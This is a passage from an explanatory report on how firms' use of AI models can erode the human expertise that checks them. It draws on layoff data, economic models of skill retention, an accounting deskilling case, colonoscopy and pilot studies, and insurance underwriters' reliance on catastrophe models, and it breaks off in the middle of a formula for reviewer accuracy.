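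Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, cut about 20 per cent of its staff in 2026, including people who check others' work, while reporting record revenue. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that most of those cut were "measurers", a group in which he included middle managers, finance and legal staff, and internal auditors. He said the company had kept its "builders", such as engineers.

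Effective challenge depends on independence, and internal auditors are independent of the people whose work they examine. Prince gave no figures for how many auditors left, and the company may have kept enough of them or found other ways to do the work. But the distinction between builders and measurers makes checking look like overhead, since a bad decision that an auditor prevented is harder to see than an engineer's output.

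Managers who stay may also do less checking. In another Korn Ferry survey, of more than 1,300 leaders, two-thirds expected managers to spend more time helping their teams through change than overseeing daily work (Lin, 2026, *'Shock absorbers'*). A firm could keep every manager and still lose some of the attention they gave to individual decisions.

### AI as the stated reason

US employers cited AI for 116,175 job cuts between January and early September 2026, more than any other reason, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas (reported in Tilo, 2026, *Companies that made 'too deep' AI cuts warned of costly rehires*). The count is based on the reasons employers gave, which may differ from their actual reasons.

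Employers can honestly attribute job cuts to AI for several reasons. Software may now do the work. Some companies have also recently cut jobs to free up money for AI, as Bussewitz (2026) notes in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts*. Others cut jobs because of what they expect AI to do later. Nita Chhinzer, a management researcher at the University of Guelph, told Canadian HR Reporter for *Are you sure you should be cutting those roles?* (2026) that companies were cutting jobs before they had made any savings from AI. Meta laid off 10 per cent of its workforce in May 2026. It had considered much deeper cuts, based on a vision of AI taking over much of employees' daily work, but did not make them.

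Companies also have reasons to exaggerate AI's role in job cuts. Investors may prefer a story about efficiency to one about weak sales, excessive hiring during the pandemic or moving work abroad. Lucy Beaumont of SHL, which sells employment tests, told Bussewitz that shareholders may love such cuts, which makes them awkward to reverse.

No available data separate the cuts that AI caused from those that firms merely blamed on it. The résumé studies help because they track the jobs people hold rather than what companies announce. They found small effects, much smaller than a reader of the 2026 headlines would expect. Part of the difference may be real, since AI can do far more in 2026 than it could in 2018. But firms have been removing layers of management for a long time, so some of these managers would probably have lost their jobs anyway.

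A firm's reason for cutting experts makes little difference to its ability to catch errors. A lender that dismisses its best underwriters to save money and calls this an AI strategy loses the same knowledge as one that replaces them with a model. But the reason matters for predicting which firms will lose their experts. If most cuts have other causes, a firm may keep its experts after adopting a model in a good year, or lose them in a bad year without adopting one.

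### Do companies regret the cuts?

Several firms have tried to get back people whose work their software could not do, as we would expect if firms often dismissed such people. The payments company Klarna began recruiting human customer-service staff again in 2025 after its chief executive admitted that its use of a chatbot to save money had gone too far. Ford hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after its AI quality-control tools fell short. But Bussewitz says it is hard to know how common such reversals are, and Beaumont points out that companies do not always publicise them.

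Surveys have not filled the gap. SHL asked more than 2,000 employees in the United States and Britain about "AI rebounding", which it defines as people returning to the same job after AI replaced them. Canadian HR Reporter says 24 per cent of younger workers reported that this had happened to them. If that held for younger workers in general, it would mean millions of people, whereas the Challenger count for 2026 is less than one in a thousand US workers. Companies don't announce every dismissal, but that can't explain such a large difference. Many respondents probably understood the question more loosely than SHL did.

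The staffing firm Robert Half, which earns money when companies hire, says that hiring managers in finance, law, marketing and healthcare have recruited people to do the same or similar work as jobs lost in AI-linked cuts. The managers' reasons included the need for human oversight and quality control, which fits the idea that the cuts had removed useful checks. Bussewitz does not report the number of managers or the wording of the question.

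Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2029 companies will rehire 30 per cent of the employees they dismissed and replaced with AI, unless they overhaul their workforce planning. Some news reports leave out the condition. The figure is a forecast, not a survey result, and Gartner sells advice on avoiding the problem it describes.

These sources are better at explaining how a firm might cut the wrong people. Chhinzer says that companies often rely on outdated job descriptions, which list tasks but leave out contributions such as spotting problems and taking initiative. Managers also tend to inflate performance ratings, so senior executives cannot easily tell who is critical to a team. Many of the checks that loan officers and nurses made were also informal. A company that compares a job description with a list of what its software can do will miss these checks, and may conclude in good faith that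 it can do without the person who made them.

### Fewer juniors, fewer future experts

A firm can keep all its current experts and still run short later if it stops training new ones. *AI is collapsing the corporate pyramid* (Allwork.Space, 2026) cites LinkedIn data showing that entry-level job listings fell 30 per cent between early 2024 and early 2025. This is weak evidence that AI is blocking careers, because employers also advertise fewer junior posts when business is uncertain, and listings do not show how many people they hired.

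The longer-run data seem to show the opposite. Babina and colleagues found that the share of employees in the lowest rank grew at firms that invested in AI. But that rank includes experienced staff, and the same firms shifted towards employees with technical degrees and data-analysis skills, so some of the newcomers may have been data scientists rather than people learning to value houses or judge borrowers.

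Losing managers can also make it harder for the remaining juniors to learn. Alongside Gartner's forecast for 2026, Businessworld reported a warning that flattening could disrupt mentoring and leave junior staff with fewer chances to develop. Max Martina, who runs a leadership consultancy, told Goldman that the biggest risk may come in ten years, if fewer people get the experience they need to become experts. This would be hard to see in headcounts. If a lender hires ten data scientists and no trainee underwriters this year, its junior headcount rises, but in ten years nobody from this year's intake will have spent a decade judging loans.

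## Why might a better model lead a firm to keep less expertise?

As a model improves, the people who check its work have fewer errors to find, so a firm has less reason to pay for their skill. If the model then fails, the firm's staff may cope worse than they would have with a poorer model. This can happen even when managers foresee it and the firm pays for every error. The argument rests mainly on economic theory, and researchers have not yet tested it by following firms as their models improve.

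### Bainbridge's ironies

The idea that automation weakens the skills of the operators who back it up goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the human operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. Both jobs require skills that operators used to gain by running the process themselves. An experienced operator can move a plant smoothly to a new output level, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target. After long enough just watching, the experienced operator may do the same. Operators also tend to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

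Diagnosing a fault depends on practice too, because people recall knowledge more easily when they use it often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The equivalent at a lender would be underwriters who learned to judge loans before the lender adopted the scorecard.

Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the most spending on training. Bainbridge suggests giving operators a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or practice on a simulator. But a firm must be willing to pay for this, and Gan and Gan show why a firm with an excellent automated check might not be.

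### Why extra skill becomes less valuable

Suppose a lender uses a model to flag applications with inflated incomes, and its staff check the same applications. The more of these the model catches, the fewer are left for even an excellent underwriter to find. Training underwriters costs the same however good the model is, so a lender with a better model has less reason to pay for it.

Gan and Gan express this by adding up the evidence from people and the automated check. In their example, the probability of missing an error is

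m = Φ(1.645 − √(0.25 + K + C))

K is the skill staff gain from training and practice, and C is the evidence from the automated check, which falls to zero during an outage. The 0.25 represents what untrained people would notice. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the result into a probability, and 1.645 sets the false-alarm rate at 5 per cent.

More skill always reduces misses in this formula, so ∂m/∂K is negative. The argument requires that

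∂²m / ∂K∂C > 0

As C rises, ∂m/∂K moves closer to zero, so an extra unit of skill prevents fewer misses. The paper's three simulated checks have C values of 2.25, 6.25 and 16. Raising K from 2 to 3 would catch another 7.5 errors in every 100 with the weakest check, 2.7 with the middle one and 0.1 with the best. During an outage, the same increase would catch another 12 in every 100.

The firm has to choose one level of skill for both outages and normal operation. A better check doesn't change the value of skill during an outage, but it makes skill less valuable the rest of the time, so the firm keeps less of it.

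This reasoning assumes that people add information in normal operation as well as during outages. If the lender's staff never looked at a file while the model was working, their skill would already be worth nothing at those times, and a better model could not make it worth less. The reasoning also requires people and the model to be substitutes. Some tools make experts more valuable, such as a model that flags strange files but needs an underwriter to work out what is wrong. The condition can also fail when the firm tolerates very few false alarms, below about 2.3 per cent, but only where people and the check together find less than half of the errors.

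### Three simulated firms

Gan and Gan simulated three firms that differ only in the quality of their automated check. Each firm bears the full cost of its missed errors and knows that its staff lose 15 per cent of their skill per period without practice or training. The check is unavailable 20 per cent of the time. Outages are infrequent but long, and each has an 88 per cent chance of continuing into the next period.

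The table shows each firm after a long period without an outage. The figures come from a model with illustrative parameters, not from measurements of real firms.

| Automated check | Routine work kept for practice (%) | Staff skill (K) | Errors detected in normal operation (%) | Detected at start of outage (%) | Detected after 5 periods of outage (%) | Detected after 10 periods (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
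| Weakest | 100 | 5.12 | 86.8 | 75.0 | 77.1 | 77.8 |
| Middle | 31 | 2.46 | 91.1 | 50.0 | 69.7 | 74.6 |
| Best | 0 | 0.48 | 99.3 | 21.5 | 62.6 | 71.5 |

People with no specific training would detect 12.6 per cent of errors on their own, so the firm with the best check has kept little more than a beginner's ability. It stops routine practice and pays only for a little training, because the first units of training are cheaper than practice.

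All three firms start rebuilding as soon as the outage begins, and within ten periods the gap between the best and worst shrinks from more than 53 points to about 6. The recovery is this quick partly because new training takes effect in the next period, whereas Khoei noted that new underwriters take a long time to train.

Over the long run, the firm with the best check still misses only 8.8 per cent of errors, against 15.0 per cent for the firm with the weakest check. During outages, however, it misses 41.3 per cent, against 23.0 per cent for the other firm. More than nine-tenths of the errors it misses occur during outages, compared with less than a third for the other firm.

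The better model's overall advantage depends on errors being equally common and equally harmful at all times. If an error missed during an outage did about 2.7 times as much damage as any other missed error, the two firms would suffer the same total harm, unless they had expected this and kept more skill. A recession could create such a difference for a lender by making its scorecard unreliable just as bad loans become more common.

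The simulation also shows firms that are used to long periods without outages spending on skill late, because skill is worth most to them once an outage has started. With the middle check, a first unit of skill is worth 4.38 during an outage but only 1.98 while the check works. If outages were just as common but struck independently in each period, it would be worth 2.46 at all times.

The firm recognises these outages when they happen. In a silent failure, it would not know to retrain anyone, and staff might still be following the model's bad output. The detection rates in the table may therefore be too high for silent failures, which worry critics of over-reliance most.

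### When people are only a fallback

The result changes if staff matter only when the AI stops working. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) separates an AI system's capability, or how good its output is when it works, from its reliability, or how often it works. In the paper, a firm decides how much to involve a worker who is less productive than the AI. Involving the worker reduces output today but preserves skill for later.

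In the basic version, where workers cannot change employer, a more capable AI in the future does not change how much practice the firm provides, because the AI's output when it works does not affect how useful the worker will be when it fails. A more reliable AI does lead the firm to cut practice, because the firm is less likely to need the worker.

A scorecard becomes more capable if it ranks borrowers better in normal times, and more reliable if it keeps working through a recession. Either improvement can reduce expertise in Gan and Gan's framework, but only greater reliability does so in this one. Which framework is more realistic depends on how a firm uses its staff. Gan and Gan's assumption fits underwriters who examine the same files as the model, while underwriters who see only the cases the model cannot handle are closer to the pure fallback assumed here.

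Reliability also makes skill harder to maintain. In Singh and colleagues' model, the share of work that must involve the worker to keep skill constant is

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here π is the chance that the AI fails, γ is the rate at which skill fades, and φ is the rate of learning. With the paper's illustrative values of 0.3 for γ and 0.5 for φ, the share rises from 57 per cent when the AI fails 45 per cent of the time to 92 per cent when it fails 5 per cent of the time. As the AI becomes more reliable, the firm therefore needs to provide more practice but has less reason to do so.

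*The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) uses the same idea to estimate that software developers would need to stay involved in 75 per cent of their work and radiologists in 92 per cent. These percentages are probably too high, because they assume that people learn only when the AI fails. A radiologist who reads each scan before seeing the AI's answer can also learn from the scans the AI gets right. Singh and colleagues try other assumptions about learning, and under some of them the share of work that needs human involvement does not rise as the AI becomes more reliable.

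Their model also predicts that a firm whose workers cannot leave will give the most practice to its least skilled staff, who are the cheapest to bring up to the standard it wants from a fallback. It lets its best workers' skills decline because they will still be good enough. If workers can leave and care strongly about building their skills, the firm may instead give its better staff more practice to attract and keep them. If they care only a little, the firm invests less than it would if they could not leave, since some of the people it trains will take their skills elsewhere.

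### Effort can disappear faster than skill

A well-trained reviewer may stop looking carefully long before losing the ability to spot errors. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans considered a firm that can let either a person or an AI system make a decision. The person must make an effort to learn which option is better, and has little reason to do so if the AI will probably decide. A firm that wants this effort may therefore give the person the final say or invest less in the AI's reliability.

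In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026) found that participants made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. Participants also gave the predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. So people can check less even when they trust the AI less than they should. Professional reviewers may behave differently, because their jobs depend on their decisions.

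Paying people to check a model's decisions can become more expensive as the model improves. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call this the "human-AI contracting paradox". Suppose that checking a case properly costs a reviewer $1 of effort and catches any mistake, and that the firm pays a bonus for every correct decision. If the model is wrong once in 20 cases, checking raises the chance of the bonus by 5 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $20 to make checking worthwhile. If the model is wrong once in 500 cases, the bonus must be at least $500, and the firm has to pay it on nearly every case.

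Such costs might lead a firm to limit its use of AI, accept occasional failures without human checks, or even choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert. But the problem depends on how the firm pays reviewers. If it could confirm each error a reviewer caught and pay only for those, the bonuses in this example would average about $1 a case, no matter how rare errors were.

### Who pays when the model is wrong?

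The three simulated firms paid for all the harm they caused, but real firms often don't. When a scorecard wrongly rejects a good borrower, the borrower suffers much of the harm. Subprime lenders passed losses on to investors by selling their loans.

Gan and Gan also simulated a firm that has the middle check but bears only 30 per cent of the harm. It keeps 0.57 units of skill and detects 23 per cent of errors at the start of an outage, compared with 2.46 units and 50 per cent for a firm that bears all the harm. A firm with the best check would detect only 21.5 per cent even if it bore all the harm.

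A guaranteed minimum level of skill deals with that problem directly. If each firm had to keep enough skill to detect at least half of errors during an outage, costs would not rise for the fully liable firms with the weakest and middle checks. For the fully liable firm with the best check, total cost per period would rise by about 15 per cent, from 0.701 to 0.807. That is still well below the middle-check firm's 1.203, so the rule would not be a reason to reject the better check.

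The same minimum would add more to the costs of firms that bear only 30 per cent of the harm, because they would have to spend more on protection that mostly benefits other people. Their costs per period would rise by 0.030 with the weakest check and by 0.190 with the best.

Liability law can make firms pay for more of the harm that model failures cause. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), which is about AI agents, argues that firms' spending on verification falls towards the minimum when nobody makes them pay for unverified failures. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026). EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to put a revised Product Liability Directive into national law, which makes it easier to prove that a complex product was defective and caused harm. The directive may do little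 for someone wrongly refused a loan because of a scorecard, since it covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial losses.

Insurance can weaken the incentive again. Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, studies professional firms that promise to pay clients if they fail to catch an AI system's mistakes. Leaving out the insurer's mark-up, the share of the savings from better skill that reaches the firm is

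r + (1 − r)q

where r is the share of the liability that the firm keeps and q is the chance that an audit reveals how skilled its staff are. A firm that insures 70 per cent of its liability and faces no audit gets 30 per cent of the savings. It has little more reason to preserve skill than a firm that was only 30 per cent liable in the first place. If the audit works half the time, its share rises to 65 per cent. Some general liability policies have excluded generative AI since January 2026, which leaves more of the risk with the firm, though these exclusions may not apply to an ordinary scorecard.

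Managers may also care less about the future than their firms do. In *The Augmentation Trap*, Caosun and Aral (2026) model workers whose skill declines as they use AI tools more. In an illustrative example, a manager who expects to stay for three years sets AI use at 26 per cent, while a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 14 per cent. The worker's skill settles at 75 per cent of its potential under the manager's choice and 86 per cent under the worker's own. The manager foresees this, but gets the extra output now and will probably have left before the loss matters.

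The firm's accounts may not reveal the problem. In simulations from *The Capability Transfer* (2026), the manager sees a saving in every figure because no account records the organisation's lost ability to adapt. Rohde instead describes managers who are mistaken about what AI can replace.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If managers are mistaken, showing them how badly their staff perform without the model might change their minds. If they have knowingly accepted the risk, the same information would have little effect, and the firm would need a minimum standard or more liability.

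### The case for letting skill go

A firm may be sensible to keep fewer experts after adopting a better model. In Gan and Gan's model, when two firms start with the same level of skill, the one with the best check has total costs per period of 0.701 and the one with the weakest has 1.835, including the harm from missed errors, even during outages. Gan and Gan also assume that more skill always catches more errors. But where experts' overrides are mostly noise, as the long record of statistical prediction suggests they sometimes are, a firm loses even less by letting the skill go.

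In some jobs, AI may be so productive that human skill is no longer worth maintaining. In Caosun and Aral's model, full automation is better in the long run when the AI alone produces more than a fully skilled person working without it. They suggest data entry and routine correspondence as examples. They list customer-service scripts among the jobs where a firm might automate fully and end up worse off.

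Some firms can also protect themselves without keeping a reserve of experts. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. A lender could similarly suspend automated approvals until it has repaired its scorecard. But a pause protects the lender while leaving customers without loans, as when online small-business lenders cut back lending in March 2020.

A second automated check can also replace a human reserve if it still works when the main check fails. A lender would need a check that used different data, because two scorecards that both used Equifax's faulty scores in 2022 would both have been wrong. A firm can also accept more false alarms during an outage. In Gan and Gan's simulation, raising the false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 per cent lets the firm with the best check detect 50.6 per cent of errors at the start of an outage instead of 21.5 per cent,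 with no extra skill. Someone then has to deal with four times as many false alarms, or customers have to wait.

The efficiency case for keeping less expertise is weakest when a firm cannot easily reverse the decision. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models people who copy their more successful peers in choosing whether to use generative AI, and who lose skill if they rely on it. Temporarily low prices can leave them dependent on AI even after prices return to their original level, because working without it has become harder. A lender that replaced its underwriters while software was cheap could face the same problem when the price rose, because returning to its old way of working would mean paying to train new underwriters.

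## How do skills fade once a model does the work, and does anyone notice?

In Gan and Gan's simulations, each firm foresees how much skill its staff will lose and decides how much to keep. An accounting company in northern Europe made no such decision, but over seven years its accountants lost the ability to do one part of their job. Neither they nor their managers noticed until the company replaced the software that had been doing it. Researchers call this skill erosion, the decline of people's ability to do a task after a system takes it over. Companies rarely let outsiders see it, and the researchers who documented this case found it by accident while asking accountants about automation in general.

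### An accounting firm that forgot a calculation

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) calls the company AccComp. An earlier paper, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), places it in Finland. AccComp has nearly 1,000 employees and does the accounting for other businesses, including energy companies with large and complicated assets.

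Part of this work is fixed asset management, which means recording how buildings, machines and vehicles lose value. It is hard in Finland because a company's accounts and taxes follow different rules. Suppose a client buys a machine for €100,000 and writes off €10,000 in the first year in its accounts but €25,000 for tax. The accountant must record the €15,000 difference and track it every year until the two sets of figures match. Otherwise, the mismatch grows and becomes hard to trace. The tax rules give little practical guidance, so accountants learn mainly from experience.

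In 2008 AccComp bought a specialised program, which the researchers call FAMSyst. Accountants entered the price of each asset and the method for writing it off. FAMSyst did the calculations and produced a report laid out like the tax office's form, with answers to questions the tax office might ask. The vendor updated it whenever the law changed. AccComp considered how to keep its expertise. FAMSyst could display the reasoning behind its figures, and the company appointed one accountant as "key user" to attend outside training and teach the others.

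FAMSyst worked well until 2015, when senior managers withdrew it because they wanted the whole company on one central system. That system had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to Excel. They had tried to tell the managers which features they would need, but they did not know everything FAMSyst did. One recalled that the managers had left out what they called a "luxury feature", which turned out to be the function that allocated the differences between accounting and tax. The key user, unhappy with the decision, left soon afterwards.

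Nothing seemed wrong for some months, until clients and the tax agency began asking about balance sheets that did not match. Nobody had allocated the differences since the switch, because none of the remaining staff knew this was necessary. One client asked how it could trust the company's figures. AccComp had to call in consultants from FAMSyst's vendor, who traced the missing amounts and produced correct tax reports.

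The accountants then taught themselves the work again. They opened old client records in FAMSyst, copied its tax report into Excel and worked backwards from the figures to the rules. They also studied the tax law, consulted colleagues in other departments and wrote manuals. The company ran workshops on example cases and made outside courses compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, their skills were clearly improving, and AccComp had begun looking for ways to automate the repetitive parts again.

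### From reliance to complacency

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with a set of feedback loops. Fixed asset work was slow and tedious, and there were two ways to lighten it. An accountant who does the work attentively gets faster with practice, but this takes years. Software brings relief immediately, and it also removes the practice through which people get faster. Once the accountants trusted FAMSyst, their own loop ran like this:

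reliance → complacency → less attention → less skill → harder manual work → more reliance

The accountants stopped following what the software was doing and rarely opened the function that explained its figures. They also stopped keeping up with tax law. One accountant, whom the researchers call Amy, often tuned out during training because any new rule would be in the software anyway. They sent reports to the tax office without checking them, although they were legally responsible for them. When the office had a question, one accountant pasted in FAMSyst's suggested reply.

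A second loop involved the managers. FAMSyst saved time, so the department performed better, and managers saw no reason to insist on training. Most accountants could skip the outside courses, and nobody tested what they knew, so they had even less reason to pay attention.

Managers who judged the team by its results would have thought it had become better at fixed assets. Errors fell, the tax office asked fewer questions and the accountants had time for other work. The accountants had no reason to suspect a problem either, because nothing they did required the missing skill. "All was well as long as we had FAMSyst in use," their team leader said. The head of the centre, who knew the subject well, discovered the gap only after the switch, when she asked where some numbers in a tax report came from and an accountant said the FAMSyst report.

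Amy and another accountant joined the department around the time FAMSyst arrived, and never learned to handle the difficult cases by hand. By 2015 their CVs showed years of experience, so a manager reading them would not have seen that they lacked this skill.

The researchers held 25 interviews with 16 people, but only four had experienced the loss of skill themselves, and they described it from memory. Those four also had a much heavier workload after the switch, which may have affected their view of the old system. Since nobody had tested them in 2008, the size of the loss is unknown. The loss may still have been worthwhile for AccComp, which had seven years of faster work before two difficult years. The researchers did not compare the costs.

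FAMSyst applied tax rules to known facts rather than making predictions. It hardly ever made a mistake, and the trouble came from its removal. But the loops require only a system that usually works and users who seldom have to manage without it, and a lender's scorecard meets both conditions in a normal year. Underwriters may stay warier than the accountants did, because they can see the scorecard's mistakes when borrowers it approved default, though they would find a lost skill harder to recover. The accountants could relearn theirs from the law and old records, and the tax office told them when they were wrong. Underwriters have no rulebook for predicting which borrowers will lose their jobs, and defaults can take years to appear.

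### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Unlike the accounting case, medicine has measurements from before and after AI was introduced. In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can analyse the video and mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

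The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had nearly 28 years' experience on average, found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4 per cent of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent after (145 of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true change could be quite small. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change, but these were too rare for the study to rule out a modest fall.

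Patients in the later group were also slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. However, they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination, and they had no comparison group of centres without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation and general trends over time as other possible explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone, in the Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

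Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. The study's later period included 734 examinations with the software and 648 without it, so the doctors were still doing almost half their work unaided. People with decades of experience seem unlikely to forget how to spot a growth while practising that often. They may instead have become used to waiting for a mark on the screen, and so looked less carefully when they worked without the software. An eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues fits this explanation, since it found that doctors' eyes moved less when they used such software. Doctors might regain the habit of looking carefully much sooner than they would regain a lost skill.

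The nearest thing to a replication is a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), which followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

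| Doctors | Before AI (%) | With AI (%) | After AI was removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |

Neither group showed a statistically significant change between the first period and the last. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss may be temporary.

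The experienced Norwegians may also never have depended on the software, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. The result does not rule out a loss of skill, because the confidence interval for this group includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the one in Poland. A loss limited to growths under 5 millimetres would not have appeared in the result.

Two other studies are more encouraging. In a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, discussed by Pedersen's team, detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. But doctors can improve over three years for other reasons, which might hide a loss of skill from using AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI did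 better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. The study had only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for the difference.

The Polish result is therefore concerning but unconfirmed, and it is the only direct evidence of deskilling in medicine that the 2026 review found.

### What pilots lose first

Airline pilots are easier to test, because researchers can turn off the automation in a simulator without endangering anyone. Gan and Gan summarise several such studies. Casner and colleagues (2014) found that pilots who relied on cockpit automation kept their hand-flying skills better than the mental skills that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position. An older review by Arthur and colleagues (1998), covering many kinds of work, found that unused skills faded faster when the task was mental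 or demanded accuracy than when it was physical.

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precision approach flown by hand. Recent flying practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school did. Pilots who practise more may differ in other ways, so this does not prove that practice made them better. But it suggests why aviation and nuclear regulators set rules about recent practice as well as qualifications.

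Judging a loan is almost entirely mental work, so these findings suggest that an underwriter's skill could fade relatively quickly. A veteran who has not assessed a borrower unaided for three years may be less useful in a crisis than their long career implies. Both points are only analogies, because an underwriter has a file and some time to think, while a pilot has to react within seconds.

### Underwriters on autopilot

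Insurers have applied the comparison with pilots to their own staff. Underwriters who insure property against storms or floods use catastrophe models, which simulate many possible disasters and estimate the losses from each. The Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party's *Systemic Risk of Modelling in Insurance* (2015) came out of a collaboration between the insurer Amlin and Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The working party also included other insurers, brokers, a Bank of England official and companies that sell catastrophe models.

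The working party's "autopilot" problem is the one Bainbridge described in automated plants, applied to underwriters who end up overseeing a model. The working party attributes the loss of skill to a lack of feedback. Experts stay sharp by making judgements and finding out how they turned out, and underwriters get less of this practice if the model makes the judgement.

The working party adds that buying a model from a vendor means "outsourcing of cognition" as well as software. The insurer then has less reason to employ people who understand models, and its decision-makers may end up unable to criticise the output or work without it. Faster reporting can make this worse. A chief underwriting officer might once have received a quarterly report in which an actuary explained the model's weaknesses, but can now call up the figures every day without that explanation. MS Amlin's *Don’t trust the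 autopilot* reports that underwriters also see departing from the model as a serious risk to their own reputations. An underwriter who spots an error may therefore keep quiet.

The danger grows when many insurers use the same model. Suppose five insurers each have their own model, and each model has an independent one-in-ten chance of badly underestimating flood losses. The chance that all five are wrong is one in 100,000. If all five buy the same model, the chance is one in ten. The average number of insurers in error is 0.5 in both cases, but with a shared model they are all wrong at once. An underwriter would also lose the warning that a competitor's different price can give, because a competitor with the same model would charge a similar price.

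Different models can make the same errors. Their developers often fit them to the same historical data, and the working party cites an experiment in which programmers working separately made similar mistakes in the same places. Models can also leave out the same losses. Before the 2011 floods in Thailand, catastrophe models did not include what a business loses when floods stop its suppliers. Lloyd's of London estimated its liability from the floods at £1.4 billion, a figure that also included direct damage.

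Firms face strong pressures to use the same few catastrophe models. These models are expensive to build, so only a few vendors make them. Regulators find familiar models easier to approve, and an executive who picks the market's usual choice is hard to blame if it fails.

Some evidence supports the argument about shared models. The Oxford researchers' simulation of an insurance market suggested that the industry is safer when firms use different models, and tests in machine learning show that combining varied models usually improves predictions. The account of underwriters on autopilot is mostly expert opinion. It draws on psychological research into expertise and on accidents such as the 2009 loss of Air France Flight 447, but the main text contains no measurements of underwriters' skill.

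The working party also designed a scorecard in which autopilot counts for 10 per cent of an insurer's total risk score. It set the weights using structured rounds of expert opinion, the simulation and a pilot experiment on underwriters' biases. The autopilot question is about the share of the model's key figures that arrive too often for anyone to review, so it measures the speed of reporting rather than any loss of skill. It is also unclear how much skill underwriters had to lose, since major disasters were always too rare to give them much feedback.

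### How fast does the ability to judge a model fade?

Nobody knows whether people who lose these skills also get worse at catching a model's errors, partly because researchers have mostly studied how well people do the job without the system. The accountants forgot how to prepare a tax report, the Polish doctors found fewer adenomas and the pilots flew by hand. A reviewer has to notice when the system's answer is wrong, which is a different ability. The accountants' system was almost never wrong, so their case can't show whether they would have caught an error. Someone might forget how to produce an answer but still recognise a bad one, or might still be able to produce good answers but trust the system too much to check.

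Evidence on how fast skills fade is just as thin. The change in Poland appeared within about three months, but it may have been a change in attention rather than skill. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues could not tell when, over seven years, the skill disappeared at AccComp.

The speed matters because retraining takes time. In an example from Gan and Gan, new training takes four periods to count, so existing skill has to last through three rounds of loss. To have one unit of skill left at the end, a firm must start with

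1 / (1 − d)³

where d is the share of skill that staff lose in each period. If they lose 10 per cent, the firm needs 1.37 units at the start. If they lose 2 per cent it needs only 1.06, but at 30 per cent it needs 2.92. A lender that planned for a 2 per cent loss when the true figure was 30 would end up with little more than a third of the skill it needed.

It is also unclear what counts as practice. An underwriter who estimates the risk before seeing the model's score may retain more skill than one who sees the score first, even if both review the same number of files. To find out, researchers would have to record how people work with a model and test them repeatedly without it, starting before the firm adopts the model.

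## Do people who review a model's output catch its errors?

Reviewers catch some of a model's errors, but they also overrule it when it is right. In experiments published between 2020 and 2023, people who had an AI's advice usually made better decisions than people without it. On average, though, they did worse than the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

Two rates determine whether reviewers make decisions more accurate. The detection rate is the share of real errors that a reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases that the reviewer flags by mistake. If the model gives yes-or-no answers and every flag reverses the answer, then

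change in accuracy = e·d − (1 − e)·f

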